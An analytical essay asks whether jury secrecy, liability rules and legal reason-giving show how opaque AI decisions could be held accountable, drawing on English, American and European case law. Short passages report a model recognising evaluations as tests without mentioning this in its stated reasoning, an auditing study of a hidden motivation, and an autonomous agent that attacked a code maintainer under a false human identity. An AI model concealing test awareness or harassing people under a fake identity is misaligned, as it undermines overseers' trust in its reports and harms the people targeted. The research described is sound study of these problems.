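# Accountability without explanation: what juries, strict liability and product liability offer for opaque AI

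## What accountability requires, and what explanation adds to it

Accountability means making someone answer for a decision, bear its consequences, or both. Courts and legislatures often pursue it by demanding reasons, but several long-standing legal mechanisms work without them. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, juries convict people without saying why. The keeper of a dangerous animal may have to pay for the harm it does even if the keeper was careful, and a manufacturer may have to pay when its product fails in a way that sound products do not. These mechanisms are relevant to artificial intelligence because AI systems now help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a longer prison sentence, and often nobody, including the company that built the system, can reliably say how it got from its input to its decision. Such a decision maker, whether a person or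 a machine, is called an opaque system.

A jury can convict someone of burglary without ever revealing which witness it believed. The law accepts the verdict, even though the defendant may lose years of liberty. But when a machine-learning model turns down a mortgage application and the bank's staff can see the score but not what drove it, the law often objects, even though the applicant loses a house purchase rather than their liberty. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called opacity "literally a legal blocker" to using AI models in mortgage assessments, where the law requires decisions to be explainable.

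If the size of the harm settled how much explanation people are owed, a convicted defendant would be owed more than a rejected mortgage applicant, not less. The difference is probably due partly to the procedure around each decision. A jury hears evidence in open court, under rules about what is admissible, and the accused has a lawyer. The mortgage applicant has none of these protections, so a stated reason may be all she has to work with. Habit may also play a part, since people have trusted juries to decide without giving reasons for centuries and have known credit models for only a few decades. How much either consideration should count depends on what people want when they ask for reasons, and that varies.

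### Explanation, justification and record

An explanation is an account of what actually produced a particular decision. A justification shows that the decision was acceptable on the evidence and the rules, whatever produced it. A record sets down what the decision maker had in front of it and considered, including the documents, the date and the version of the software. "Giving reasons" can mean any of these. A careful judge's written judgment usually supplies all three, so it is easy to miss that one can be given without the others.

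Suppose the bank's rule is to lend only if repayments would take less than 35 per cent of the applicant's income. The engineers ask the applicant to fill in the form again and discover that the software reads any income typed with a comma as zero. They now have a complete explanation for the refusal, but no justification, because she earns enough to qualify, and no record, because the bank kept nothing from the original application.

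Suppose instead that nobody can trace the model's output and the bank again kept no record, but the applicant's own payslips show that repayments would have taken half her income. The refusal was justified, though nobody can explain why the model produced it. Now suppose the bank logged every document and every score, but nobody can say how the documents led to the scores, and the payslips put her comfortably within the rule. The bank then has a record of the refusal, but no explanation or justification for it.

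People produce the same mismatches. A loan officer might refuse an applicant because he dislikes her accent, then write a memo citing her real debts. The memo gives a sound justification for the refusal but a false explanation of it. Whether this should matter legally is disputed. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, defend what they call the universal inscrutability argument. They argue that nobody knows in mechanistic detail how either a brain or a language model reaches a legal decision, so the law should require no more explanation from a machine than it already requires from officials. In their view, the law requires justifying reasons of good quality.

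Sarid and Ben-Zvi say that administrative law looks for motivating reasons, meaning the factors the official actually considered. They add that humans are not black boxes in that respect, because one can ask them what moved them and then test the answer. Slosser and Olsen reply that an official who gives reasons is reconstructing the institution's motives, not her own. People also tend to fit explanations to their own behaviour after the event.

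This reply seems right for a question like whether a tax assessment is correct. It works less well for the loan officer's memo. Discrimination law in many countries forbids refusing someone because of her origin even when a lawful ground was available, so the complaint is entirely about what actually led to the refusal. Justification serves much of the legal purpose of requiring reasons, but some of the rest requires an explanation or other evidence of how the decision was made.

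### Whether accountability can do without explanation

A widely used definition of accountability includes explanation. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to test whether European Union bodies suffered from accountability deficits. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

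Under Bovens's definition, publishing data is not enough, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consulting the public beforehand does not count either, because accounting happens after the fact. Bovens includes consequences because their possibility distinguishes being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". The definition uses "consequences" rather than "sanctions" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still secure redress. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens also distinguishes accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise in a good official, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold an actor to account. Juries and liability rules are mechanisms in this sense.

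If accountability includes a duty to explain, the obvious objection is that accountability without explanation is a contradiction. A company that pays for whatever damage its software does, but never explains why the damage happened, would not be accountable. More than one author defines accountability this way. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes the relationship as usually having three major steps, the first of which is the duty to give reasons.

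The definition requires the actor to explain its own conduct. With AI, the actor is the developer that builds the system or the deployer that uses it. A bank can explain why it bought a model, how it tested it and what it did when complaints arrived, yet be unable to explain any individual refusal. So the owner of an opaque system can still give an account of a sort.

The more ambitious reply is that bearing the consequences is itself a form of accountability. Bovens mentions a scheme by the political scientist Jonathan Koppell that counts liability as one of five dimensions of accountability, alongside transparency, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness. Bovens rejects schemes that broad mainly because researchers would struggle to measure whether an organisation satisfied them. That is a fair concern in research on European agencies, but it has little force when a court has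 ordered a company to pay.

This reply draws most of its support from private law, the law of claims between individuals and companies. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show what a careful person in the defendant's position would have done, and that the defendant did less. Strict liability is liability for causing harm, whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. Both kinds of liability require causation, a link between the harm and the defendant's act or product. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without that act or product, and they also refuse claims where the link is too remote.

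Strict liability keeps most of the relationship Bovens describes. A forum hears both sides and decides whether the defendant caused the harm, and consequences follow, but the forum does not examine how careful the defendant was. That seems enough to call this accountability, though a company that treats damages as a running cost may pay for years without ever answering the question its victims most want to ask.

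Compensation also requires someone who can pay it. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) start from Bovens's definition and argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions leave nobody who can answer or bear consequences, however hard anyone tries. An AI system cannot be sued or imprisoned, and its operator may be impossible to find. The researchers drew up 20 diagnostic questions from a review of 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, then applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision. They found 17 of the 20 conditions the questions test for. In the incident they examined, an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer maintainer of an open-source project who had rejected its code. The agent operated under an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. The researchers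 chose this case because it was striking, so it is not evidence of how common such arrangements are, but it shows that liability can fail for reasons unrelated to explanation.

### What reasons do for the law

Payment can replace reasons only if it serves the same purposes. Kochan (2026), in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving*, collects the benefits that lawyers claim for giving reasons, and relies at several points on Frederick Schauer's article "Giving Reasons" (1995).

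Schauer argues that giving a reason commits the giver to applying it in similar cases. If a bank says it refused a mortgage because the applicant changed jobs twice in a year, and then lends to someone else who did the same, people can ask why. This commitment lets reasons guide later cases and lets courts build precedent from them. A refusal without a reason creates no such commitment. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether the stated reason actually produced the decision, because it binds the bank either way.

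Finding errors is a different task. In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ashley Deeks argues that judges should insist on explanations of algorithmic outputs, partly because seeing how a system reaches its results lets observers spot mistakes and bias. A plausible justification can make errors harder to find, as the loan officer's memo does. But Deeks also describes audits that check a system's outputs for signs of bias or error without looking inside it, so explanation is not the only way to find errors.

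Having to give reasons also constrains the decision-maker, because an official who expects others to read and criticise her reasons is likely to think harder before deciding. Deeks's *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) argues that some of this benefit survives even in classified national security decisions, where other officials or foreign allies read the reasons but the public does not. Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (2025) treats closer adherence to legal rules as an expected effect of written reasons that researchers still need to test. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for software, since adding text about a score after a model has produced it does not make the scoring more rigorous.

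A person who wants to challenge a decision needs something specific to dispute. Kochan describes reasons as a testable reference point. If the mortgage applicant learns that the bank counted a debt she has already repaid, for example, she can send the receipt. The stakes are higher in criminal courts, where some judges consult algorithms that predict whether a defendant will offend again. Deeks warns that an opaque prediction can undercut the right to present a defence.

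The remaining function concerns the person affected by the decision. Schauer writes that giving reasons "may be a sign of respect". Kochan also quotes a stronger view from administrative law, that "unreasoned coercion denies our moral agency" because it treats people as objects of power. This function looks the hardest to replace, because an applicant learns nothing about her own refusal from an audit of ten thousand others or from compensation.

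Still, legal institutions act without giving reasons more often than the law's reputation suggests. Kochan notes that American legislatures and courts, and for the most part the President, have no legal duty to give reasons. Katz and Zamir observe that many judicial decisions include no detailed reasons, or none at all. The US Supreme Court increasingly issues unexplained orders, known as its shadow docket, and *Within the Sound of Silence* uses them to question whether reasons are always desirable, since they can conflict with other values in the legal process. Juries are therefore not the only legal decision-makers that give no reasons, but this comparison should not be given too much weight, because the shadow docket has been strongly criticized for its lack of explanation.

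### In what sense current AI is opaque

Some AI systems are opaque only because their owners withhold information. A company may keep its training data or test results private to protect trade secrets. This is the easiest kind of opacity for the law to deal with, since a court can order disclosure.

A court could receive every number in a machine-learning model and still understand very little, because the system adjusts its own parameters during training in ways its programmers do not dictate. Deeks describes three options. Developers can build a simpler model that people can follow, often with some loss of accuracy. They can describe an opaque model from the outside by giving its purpose, the data they used and its test results. Or they can try to reconstruct the model's reasoning, which is what the research field of interpretability attempts. An outside description adds to the record and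 may help with justification, but only reconstruction aims to explain a particular decision.

People can ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to explain their answers. Many models also write out their reasoning before answering, in what researchers call a chain of thought, but this text can omit factors that affected the answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool for checking for such omissions. One copy of a model turns the internal activity of a second copy (long lists of numbers) into ordinary sentences, and a third copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the sentences alone. Training rewards the first and third copies when the rebuilt numbers closely match the originals.

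Anthropic applied the tool to its own model, Claude, during a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code. The tool found signs that Claude had registered the situation as a test 16 per cent of the time, although Claude's written reasoning never mentioned it. It found such signs on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a common coding benchmark, and in under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. If a model can recognise a test and leave that out of its reasoning, its good behaviour in the test and its stated reasons are both weaker evidence for a court or regulator than they appear.

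Anthropic reports that the tool sometimes invents details that are not in the original text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) adds that the training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. The 16 and 26 per cent figures are therefore rough, though the gap between them and the figure for ordinary use suggests that the tool is detecting something real. In another experiment, Anthropic gave a model a hidden motivation and asked an auditor to find it. The tool raised the auditor's success rate from less than 3 per cent to between 12 and 15 per cent, so the auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time.

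Written reasoning may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic once aimed mainly to fully understand the mechanisms inside neural networks, but it now puts more of its effort into work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering, which Smith and colleagues announced in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

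Some researchers are more optimistic about full understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence and that a network's individual units, its neurons, are mostly interpretable. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Preliminary audits of a recent model, Qwen3-32B, suggest that roughly 90 per cent have one main function (counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately) and that 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on the thresholds used. But a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also finds that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.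 *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), separate work from a programme at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled.

If these results hold up, some systems that are now considered opaque may not remain so. But more work is needed, because knowing what each part of a network does is different from knowing how the parts combined to refuse one applicant. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and a mortgage decision depends on much more than one fact.

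## Why juries need not give reasons, and what protects the accused instead

A jury is opaque for a different reason from a neural network. Most jurors could probably say something about why they voted as they did, but English and American courts will rarely listen to them after the verdict, and in England a juror who describes the deliberations to a friend commits a crime. The accused gets procedural protections instead of reasons. European judges have split over the newer question of whether those protections must also let a convicted person understand the verdict.

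### How the jury room stays closed

In 1670 a London jury refused to convict two Quakers, William Penn and William Mead, of unlawful assembly after Penn preached in the street. The court fined the jurors for ignoring the evidence and jailed those who would not pay. One of them, Edward Bushell, petitioned for his release, and Chief Justice John Vaughan freed him in a decision known as Bushell's Case. Vaughan reasoned that a judge who punishes jurors for a wrong verdict assumes he knows everything they knew. He might not, because jurors could then draw on their own knowledge of the neighbourhood. Even when they had heard the same witness, a judge and a juror could honestly draw different conclusions. Since then, jurors in England have not had to defend a verdict to anyone who could punish them for it.

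That left open whether the losing side could use a juror's own account to attack the verdict. English judges had sometimes listened to such accounts, but in *Vaise v. Delaval* (1785) Lord Mansfield refused to read sworn statements from two jurors who said the jury had decided by tossing a coin. He said that jurors should not incriminate themselves, so such evidence had to come from someone else.

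American courts adopted Mansfield's rule, and Congress enacted a strict version in 1975 as Federal Rule of Evidence 606(b) (*Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado*, US Supreme Court, 2017). When someone challenges a verdict, a juror may not testify about anything said or done during deliberations, what affected any juror's vote, or any juror's mental processes. Jurors may still testify that prejudicial information reached them from outside, that an outsider put improper pressure on one of them, or that someone wrote the wrong verdict on the form.

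The distinction between internal and external influences on a jury can produce odd results. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), men convicted of fraud offered evidence that jurors had drunk at lunch, taken drugs and slept through afternoons of the trial. The Supreme Court classed drink and drugs as internal influences, comparable to illness or lack of sleep, and excluded the jurors' testimony. It pointed to four other protections: the trial court can question jurors before the trial, everyone in the courtroom can watch them during it, jurors can report one another before the verdict, and people who were not on the jury can give evidence afterwards. The Court accepted that some bad verdicts would stand, but doubted "that the jury system could survive such efforts to perfect it".

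The leading English decision is the House of Lords' *Regina v. Connor and another* (2004), which lawyers usually call *R v Mirza* after an appeal heard with it. Mirza had moved to England from Pakistan in 1988, and he used an interpreter at his trial for indecently assaulting his stepdaughter. The jury sent a note asking whether a man who had lived in the country so long would typically need one. The judge told the jurors not to hold his use of an interpreter against him. They convicted him by ten votes to two. Six days later, one juror wrote to his barrister that some of the others had regarded the interpreter as a ploy from the beginning and had shouted her down when she objected. In Connor's case, a juror wrote that some jurors thought only one of the two defendants might be guilty of a wounding but convicted both to "teach them a lesson". Four of the five Law Lords held that no court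 could consider either letter, and the convictions in both cases stood.

Lord Hope, in the majority, thought there could not be one rule for racist prejudice and another for every other kind. Thirteen years later the US Supreme Court drew that distinction. A Colorado jury had convicted Miguel Angel Peña-Rodriguez of harassment and unlawful sexual contact with two teenage sisters. Two jurors then told his lawyer that a third, a former law enforcement officer, had argued that "he did it because he's Mexican". The same juror dismissed the alibi witness as "an illegal", although the witness had testified that he was a legal resident.

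The Court held in Peña-Rodriguez, by five votes to three, that courts must set jury secrecy aside when a juror clearly states that he relied on racial stereotypes or animus to convict. The statement must cast serious doubt on the fairness of the deliberations and tend to show that racial hostility was a significant motive for the juror's vote, so an offhand remark is not enough. The majority did not decide how much proof a judge needs before ordering a new trial. This is a rare case in which American courts examine a juror's actual motives. Ample evidence of guilt does not settle the matter, just as the applicant's real debts did not settle the complaint against the prejudiced loan officer.

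### The argument over secrecy

The main argument for secrecy is that jurors speak more freely if nobody can quote them later. Justice Louise Arbour of the Supreme Court of Canada, whom both sides in the House of Lords cited, thought this mattered most when a jury was considering acquitting an unpopular defendant or someone accused of a repulsive crime. She also wanted to protect jurors from harassment and reprisals. She was less convinced that verdicts need to be final, because a legal system that allows generous appeals already accepts that some are not.

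Lord Hope added that a juror's letter is only an allegation, so a court would have to interview its author and then the people she accused. Every future juror would know this could happen. Justice Samuel Alito observed in his Peña-Rodriguez dissent that a juror who gave in to the majority may have second thoughts, or may face angry neighbours and want to disown the verdict.

Lord Steyn, the lone dissenter in *Mirza*, thought his colleagues were accepting wrongful convictions to keep the system efficient. Juries decided only about 1 per cent of English criminal cases, but these were the most serious. He also found the existing distinctions between what courts could and could not investigate absurd. In an earlier case, *R v Young*, some jurors had consulted a ouija board at their hotel, and the Court of Appeal had investigated. Prosecution counsel conceded that the court could also investigate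 the use of a ouija board in the jury room, but felt bound to argue that it could not hear evidence that jurors had tossed a coin there.

Seventeen American jurisdictions already let jurors testify about racial bias before 2017, some for more than half a century. The majority in Peña-Rodriguez saw no sign there of the harms that opponents of openness predict, such as more harassment of jurors or less candid discussion. This is reassuring about a narrow exception to secrecy, but it is weak evidence about abolishing secrecy altogether. The benefits of secrecy are also hard to measure, because researchers cannot freely ask jurors what they discussed.

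Alito's best argument is about the limits of the exception for racial bias. He imagines two prisoners in one cell. One had a juror who hated his race, and the other had a juror who hated the football team on his jersey. Neither had an impartial jury, but only the first can use what was said in the jury room to challenge his conviction. The majority replied that racial bias is a recurring evil that threatens the whole justice system, whereas the misconduct in *Tanner* was an aberration. That explains why courts care more about racial bias, but it does little to help the second prisoner. His case is at least as good a reason to widen the exception as to abolish it.

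England has kept the general rule, and the *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* makes it an offence, with some exceptions, to disclose jurors' statements, arguments or votes, or to ask for them. According to a judgment published by the National Archives, the Court of Appeal's practice after *Mirza* is to examine each complaint and, exceptionally, ask the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, to make inquiries.

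### What the accused gets instead

Protection begins with the choice of jurors. In the United States, the judge and lawyers question potential jurors and can remove anyone who appears biased. Each side may also reject some people without giving a reason, though not because of their race. English courts ask far fewer questions and rely mainly on random selection. Questioning works only if people answer honestly and recognise their own prejudices. In the Colorado case, the court asked potential jurors about their fairness in writing and again in person, and defence counsel asked too, but the juror who later talked about Mexican men raised no concern.

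Rules of evidence limit what the jury hears. A judge can exclude a forced confession or an unreliable rumour, and can stop the case if the prosecution's evidence is too weak to support a conviction. Excluding evidence partly serves the purpose that reasons serve elsewhere, because jurors cannot rely on evidence they never heard. It works less well when jurors hear inadmissible evidence and are told to disregard it.

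Judges also direct jurors on the law. The survey of European practice in the European Court of Human Rights' *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010) describes how judges in England and Ireland sum up the evidence, explain the elements of the offence and set out the steps that lead from the jury's findings of fact to a verdict. They do this in open court, so the defence can object and an appeal court can overturn a conviction if the directions were wrong. The directions give a public account of how the jury should have reasoned, but nobody can be sure that the jury followed them. Mirza's judge gave a good direction about the interpreter, and if the juror's letter was accurate, some of the other jurors ignored it.

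Belgian jurors once received much less guidance. Before they deliberated, the foreman read out an instruction that reduced their duties to one question: "Are you inwardly convinced?" Since 2010 the foreman has told them instead that they may convict only if the admitted evidence shows guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

Voting rules reduce the chance that one juror's mistake or prejudice decides the case. Since *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), American juries have had to be unanimous to convict someone of a serious offence. English judges may accept a majority of ten to two if the jury has tried and failed to reach a unanimous verdict. In Belgium, when Taxquet was on trial, the law required only a majority, and a tied vote meant acquittal.

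These rules require jurors to agree on the verdict, but sometimes on little else. In *Schad v. Arizona* (1991), the US Supreme Court upheld a murder conviction although some jurors might have thought the killing was premeditated while others thought it happened during a robbery. Jurors who split this way would have no shared reason to give, even if the law allowed them to give one.

Asking a jury precise questions can reveal more about how it reached its verdict. In an ordinary verdict, the jury declares the defendant guilty or not guilty. In a special verdict, it answers questions of fact and the judge applies the law to the answers. American judges use special verdicts in civil cases but distrust them in criminal ones, because a sequence of questions can lead jurors towards conviction step by step. In *United States v. Spock* (1969), a federal appeal court overturned the convictions of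 several campaigners against the Vietnam draft, partly because the trial judge had put ten such questions to the jury. Several European countries instead treat questions as a protection for the accused. According to the survey in *Taxquet*, seven gave their juries lists of specific questions.

### Reviewing a verdict that has no reasons

An appeal court can check whether the evidence supports a conviction even when the jury has given no reasons. In *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a court must overturn a conviction unless a rational decision maker could have found every element of the crime proved beyond reasonable doubt. Jackson had admitted shooting a woman, but claimed self-defence and argued that he had been too drunk to plan a murder. The trial judge, sitting without a jury, convicted him. The Supreme Court left the conviction in place because it concluded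 that a rational judge or jury could have found premeditation.

Courts apply the same test to juries. They take the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, assuming that the jury believed the prosecution's witnesses wherever accounts conflicted, and ask whether any rational jury could have convicted. The Supreme Court said in *Jackson* that this does not involve examining the reasoning the decision maker actually used, even if that reasoning is known.

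A court reviewing the sufficiency of the evidence therefore examines whether the evidence justifies the verdict, not what explains the jurors' votes. Suppose a burglary defendant's fingerprints were on the broken window and the stolen watch was in his flat. His conviction would be upheld even if several jurors voted guilty because they disliked his tattoos. But if the prosecution had proved only that he lived nearby, the conviction would be overturned, however conscientiously the jurors deliberated.

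Sufficiency review gives the accused some protection, but not much. One confident but mistaken eyewitness can supply enough evidence to uphold a conviction, because appeal judges assume that the jury was entitled to believe her. Yet American courts rely on this review to excuse visibly irrational verdicts. In *United States v. Powell* (1984), the Supreme Court let a conviction stand although it contradicted the same jury's acquittal on a related charge, partly because sufficiency review already protected the defendant against an irrational jury. English appeal judges apply a wider test, asking whether the conviction is safe, but *Mirza* still bars them from considering what jurors said to one another.

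### Taxquet and the right to understand a verdict

Even with these protections, a convicted person may not learn why the jury found against him. In October 2003 Richard Taxquet went on trial in Liège with seven co-defendants, accused of murdering a senior politician and attempting to murder the politician's partner. At the end of the trial, which lasted more than two months, the presiding judge put 32 questions to the jury. Four concerned Taxquet: whether he was guilty of the killing and of the attempted killing, and whether each was premeditated. The jury answered yes to all four, and the court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

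In January 2009 seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights decided that this had violated his right to a fair trial. They said the court that convicted him should have given precise reasons for the jury's answer to each question. The Belgian government asked for a rehearing before the Grand Chamber, a panel of 17 judges, and Britain, Ireland and France intervened to defend their own systems. Ireland argued that requiring juries to give reasons would change the essence of jury trial.

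The Grand Chamber retreated from the earlier ruling and held that the European Convention on Human Rights does not require jurors to give reasons. But it added that "the accused, and indeed the public, must be able to understand the verdict", and called this a vital safeguard against arbitrariness. Directions from the judge, precise questions to the jury and the possibility of appeal can all contribute to this safeguard, and the court looks at the proceedings as a whole.

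Belgium still lost, unanimously. The judges compared Taxquet's trial with that of Maurice Papon, a French official whom a jury convicted in 1998 of complicity in crimes against humanity for his part in the deportation of Jews during the Second World War. Papon's jury had answered 768 questions, and the European court had decided in 2001 that their precision made up for the lack of reasons. Taxquet's four questions used the same wording as those about his co-defendants and mentioned no specific facts about what he had done. The indictment did not help, since it recounted the investigation in detail but failed to identify the evidence against him. The Grand Chamber listed examples of what he could not work out:

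- how his involvement differed from that of his co-defendants
- what part the jury thought he had played in relation to them
- why the jury had found premeditated murder rather than simple murder
- why it had treated two co-defendants as less involved, which earned them lighter sentences
- why it had found premeditation in the attempt on the partner's life

He also had no ordinary appeal. Belgium's highest court could review only points of law. The trial judges could send a case to a new jury if they unanimously believed the first had made a substantive error, but according to the government, this had happened only three times.

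The lack of reasons also made another safeguard impossible to check. An anonymous informer had told the police that Taxquet pressed for the killing to happen before the summer holidays. The trial court ruled that the tip had no value as proof and refused to have the informer questioned. The European Court of Human Rights observed that, without reasons, nobody could tell whether the jury had relied on the tip.

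The Grand Chamber repeatedly refers to understanding "why" the jury convicted, but its approval of the Papon trial suggests that it doesn't require a full explanation. The jury in that trial answered 768 questions, which committed it to a long list of findings. A reader can check whether those findings fit together and support the verdict, but they need not reveal which witness the jurors believed or why. The answers therefore justify the conviction more fully than they explain it.

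The ruling still had wide effects. By late 2016 the court had found similar violations in nine more Belgian cases and three French ones. In one of these, *Agnelet v. France* (2013), the first trial ended in an acquittal, but the prosecutor appealed and a second trial ended in a conviction. The defendant could hardly tell from simple yes or no answers why the outcome had changed.

### Lhermitte and the limits of understanding

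In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights considered how much a defendant must be able to understand about a jury's verdict. Geneviève Lhermitte had killed her five children and then tried to kill herself. She admitted the killings, so the main question at trial was whether she had been responsible for her actions. Three psychiatrists had reported before the trial that severe anxiety and depression profoundly impaired her judgment but did not destroy it. During the trial, her own psychiatrist produced two letters in which Lhermitte described her fears and suicidal thoughts. In the second, she warned that she would take her children with her. After examining her again, all three experts now believed that she had been incapable of controlling her actions.

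The jury convicted her of premeditated murder without saying why it disagreed with the experts, and the court sentenced her to life in prison. The Grand Chamber found no violation, by ten votes to seven. The majority reasoned that a guilty verdict necessarily meant the jury thought her responsible, and that the trial had concentrated on this issue. Her lawyer had not objected to the questions put to the jury. The sentencing judgment also mentioned her resolve and the "cold blood" in which she had acted. The professional judges who drafted that judgment had not been present for the deliberations on guilt, but they had attended the whole trial and discussed the sentence with the jurors. The experts had themselves described their conclusions as informed opinion rather than scientific truth.

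The seven dissenters, who included the court's president, Guido Raimondi, thought Lhermitte was entitled to know why the jury had rejected a unanimous expert opinion. The indictment could not explain this, because the prosecutor had written it before the experts changed their minds, and the questions put to the jury were in standard form. In the dissenters' view, neither the sentencing judgment nor the later appeal ruling could supply the reasons, because neither was written by those who had reached the verdict. When the Belgian government suggested it was "not hard to imagine" that the jurors had made up their minds before they heard the new report, the dissenters replied that imagining is almost the opposite of stating reasons.

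On this point the dissent seems more convincing. Lhermitte could tell what the jury had concluded about her responsibility, and the sentencing judgment offered a clue to its thinking. But she could not tell from either what the jurors made of the new report, or whether they took it seriously. The evidence may well have justified the verdict, since jurors are free to disagree with psychiatrists. But the majority comes close to treating a possible justification for the verdict as enough for the accused to understand it.

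### Juries that do give reasons

Spain requires its juries to give reasons. The jury lists the facts it considers proved and those it considers not proved, then declares the defendant guilty or not guilty. It also briefly states which evidence it relied on and why it accepted or rejected particular facts, and records what happened during its discussions without identifying who said what. Geneva also required its juries to give reasons, after Switzerland's Federal Court ruled in 1991 that yes or no answers were insufficient. According to the survey in *Taxquet*, no other European system in which jurors decide guilt without judges required reasons. Both examples show that a lay jury can give reasons without disclosing individual votes, so the secrecy of deliberations depends less on withholding reasons than Ireland suggested.

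Belgium changed its law in December 2009, before the Grand Chamber ruled. Jurors continued to decide guilt alone, but the professional judges then joined them to write down the main reasons. Norway's Supreme Court required judges to explain a conviction in exceptional cases, without the jury's help.

Judge Sverre Erik Jebens, who agreed with the result in *Taxquet*, doubted that either arrangement would help. The judges had not heard the deliberations, so the reasons they drafted might not reflect what the jurors thought, and the accused might learn no more than from a bare verdict. His objection is stronger against the Norwegian arrangement, since the Belgian jurors could correct a draft. But twelve people who reached a verdict for different reasons may accept whatever wording a judge proposes, and the written justification could be sound even if none of them had it in mind when voting.

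Belgium has partly addressed this concern. Since February 2016, the judges have taken part in the deliberations on guilt, although only jurors vote. Those who write the reasons now hear the discussion, but the jurors no longer deliberate alone. In France, where judges and jurors already decided guilt together, a 2011 law requires the presiding judge or a colleague to set out the main evidence that persuaded them. The statement can be short; in 2015 the European Court of Human Rights accepted one that was a single page of bullet points.

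### Who answers for the verdict

Jurors are not accountable for their verdict under any of the definitions that Bovens considers. No forum can make an English or American juror defend it, and even a Spanish juror gives reasons only as part of a group and faces no penalty if those reasons are poor. Jurors are accountable for misconduct, however. The *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* makes it a crime for jurors to research the case or otherwise show that they intend to decide it on something other than the evidence. According to Crown Prosecution Service guidance, even before the Act a court had held a juror in contempt for a Facebook post that suggested strong prejudice against the defendant.

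The court answers for the procedure. It must defend its choice of jurors, its rulings on evidence, its directions and its questions, and a higher court can overturn the conviction if these were inadequate. The state may also have to answer. In Taxquet's case, the European Court of Human Rights ordered Belgium to pay him 4,000 euros in compensation without anyone questioning the jurors.

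## Does the acceptance of juries justify opaque AI?

If courts can imprison people on unexplained verdicts, it may seem inconsistent to reject an AI system because nobody can explain its decisions. The argument runs as follows:

1. The law accepts unexplained verdicts on the gravest matters it deals with.
2. It accepts them because the safeguards around a jury make its verdicts reliable and fair enough.
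3. Developers and deployers can surround an AI system with equivalent safeguards.
4. So opacity alone is no reason to rule an AI system out.

Someone could accept this conclusion and still think that every AI system now in use is too inaccurate or too biased for its job.

### Whether people accept unexplained verdicts

England and the United States accept jury verdicts without reasons, but Spain requires its juries to give reasons, and since *Taxquet* European states have had to make sure that the accused can understand the verdict. Someone who wants equal treatment for juries and AI could therefore demand more explanation from juries rather than less from AI. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) gives this view some support by arguing that an opaque decision can threaten the autonomy of the people it affects even when the decider, human or AI, does its job excellently.

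People may also tolerate opaque human decisions because they fail to notice the opacity. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people worry more about algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (research summarised by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society). If so, public comfort with juries is weak evidence that unexplained verdicts are acceptable.

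### How reliable juries are

Researchers rarely know whether a defendant was really guilty, so they compare the jury's verdict with the judge's opinion. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 American judges how they would have decided criminal cases that juries had tried in their courts. They collected answers on 3,576 trials and published the results in *The American Jury* (1966).

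In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2004), Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues repeated part of the earlier study with 318 trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Phoenix area, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. They asked judges to record their own verdicts before hearing the jury's, and asked jurors how strong the evidence was. Both studies counted a hung jury as half a conviction and half an acquittal.

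| | Kalven and Zeisel | Eisenberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and jury both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Judge and jury both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Jury acquits, judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Jury convicts, judge would acquit | 3% | 6% |

The overall agreement rates, 78 and 75 per cent, are close even though the studies were almost 50 years apart, but agreement varied by place. Judge and jury agreed in 88 or 89 per cent of cases in Los Angeles and the Phoenix area, but in only about 65 per cent in the Bronx and Washington. This may be because different kinds of cases reached trial in each place.

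Confusion about the evidence does not seem to explain why jurors disagreed with judges. Judges and juries agreed in 76 per cent of the cases that judges rated as simple and 81 per cent of those rated as medium in complexity. They agreed in only seven of the 13 most complex cases, but 13 cases are too few to show much. Eisenberg and colleagues think juries and judges disagree mainly because juries want stronger evidence than judges do before they convict.

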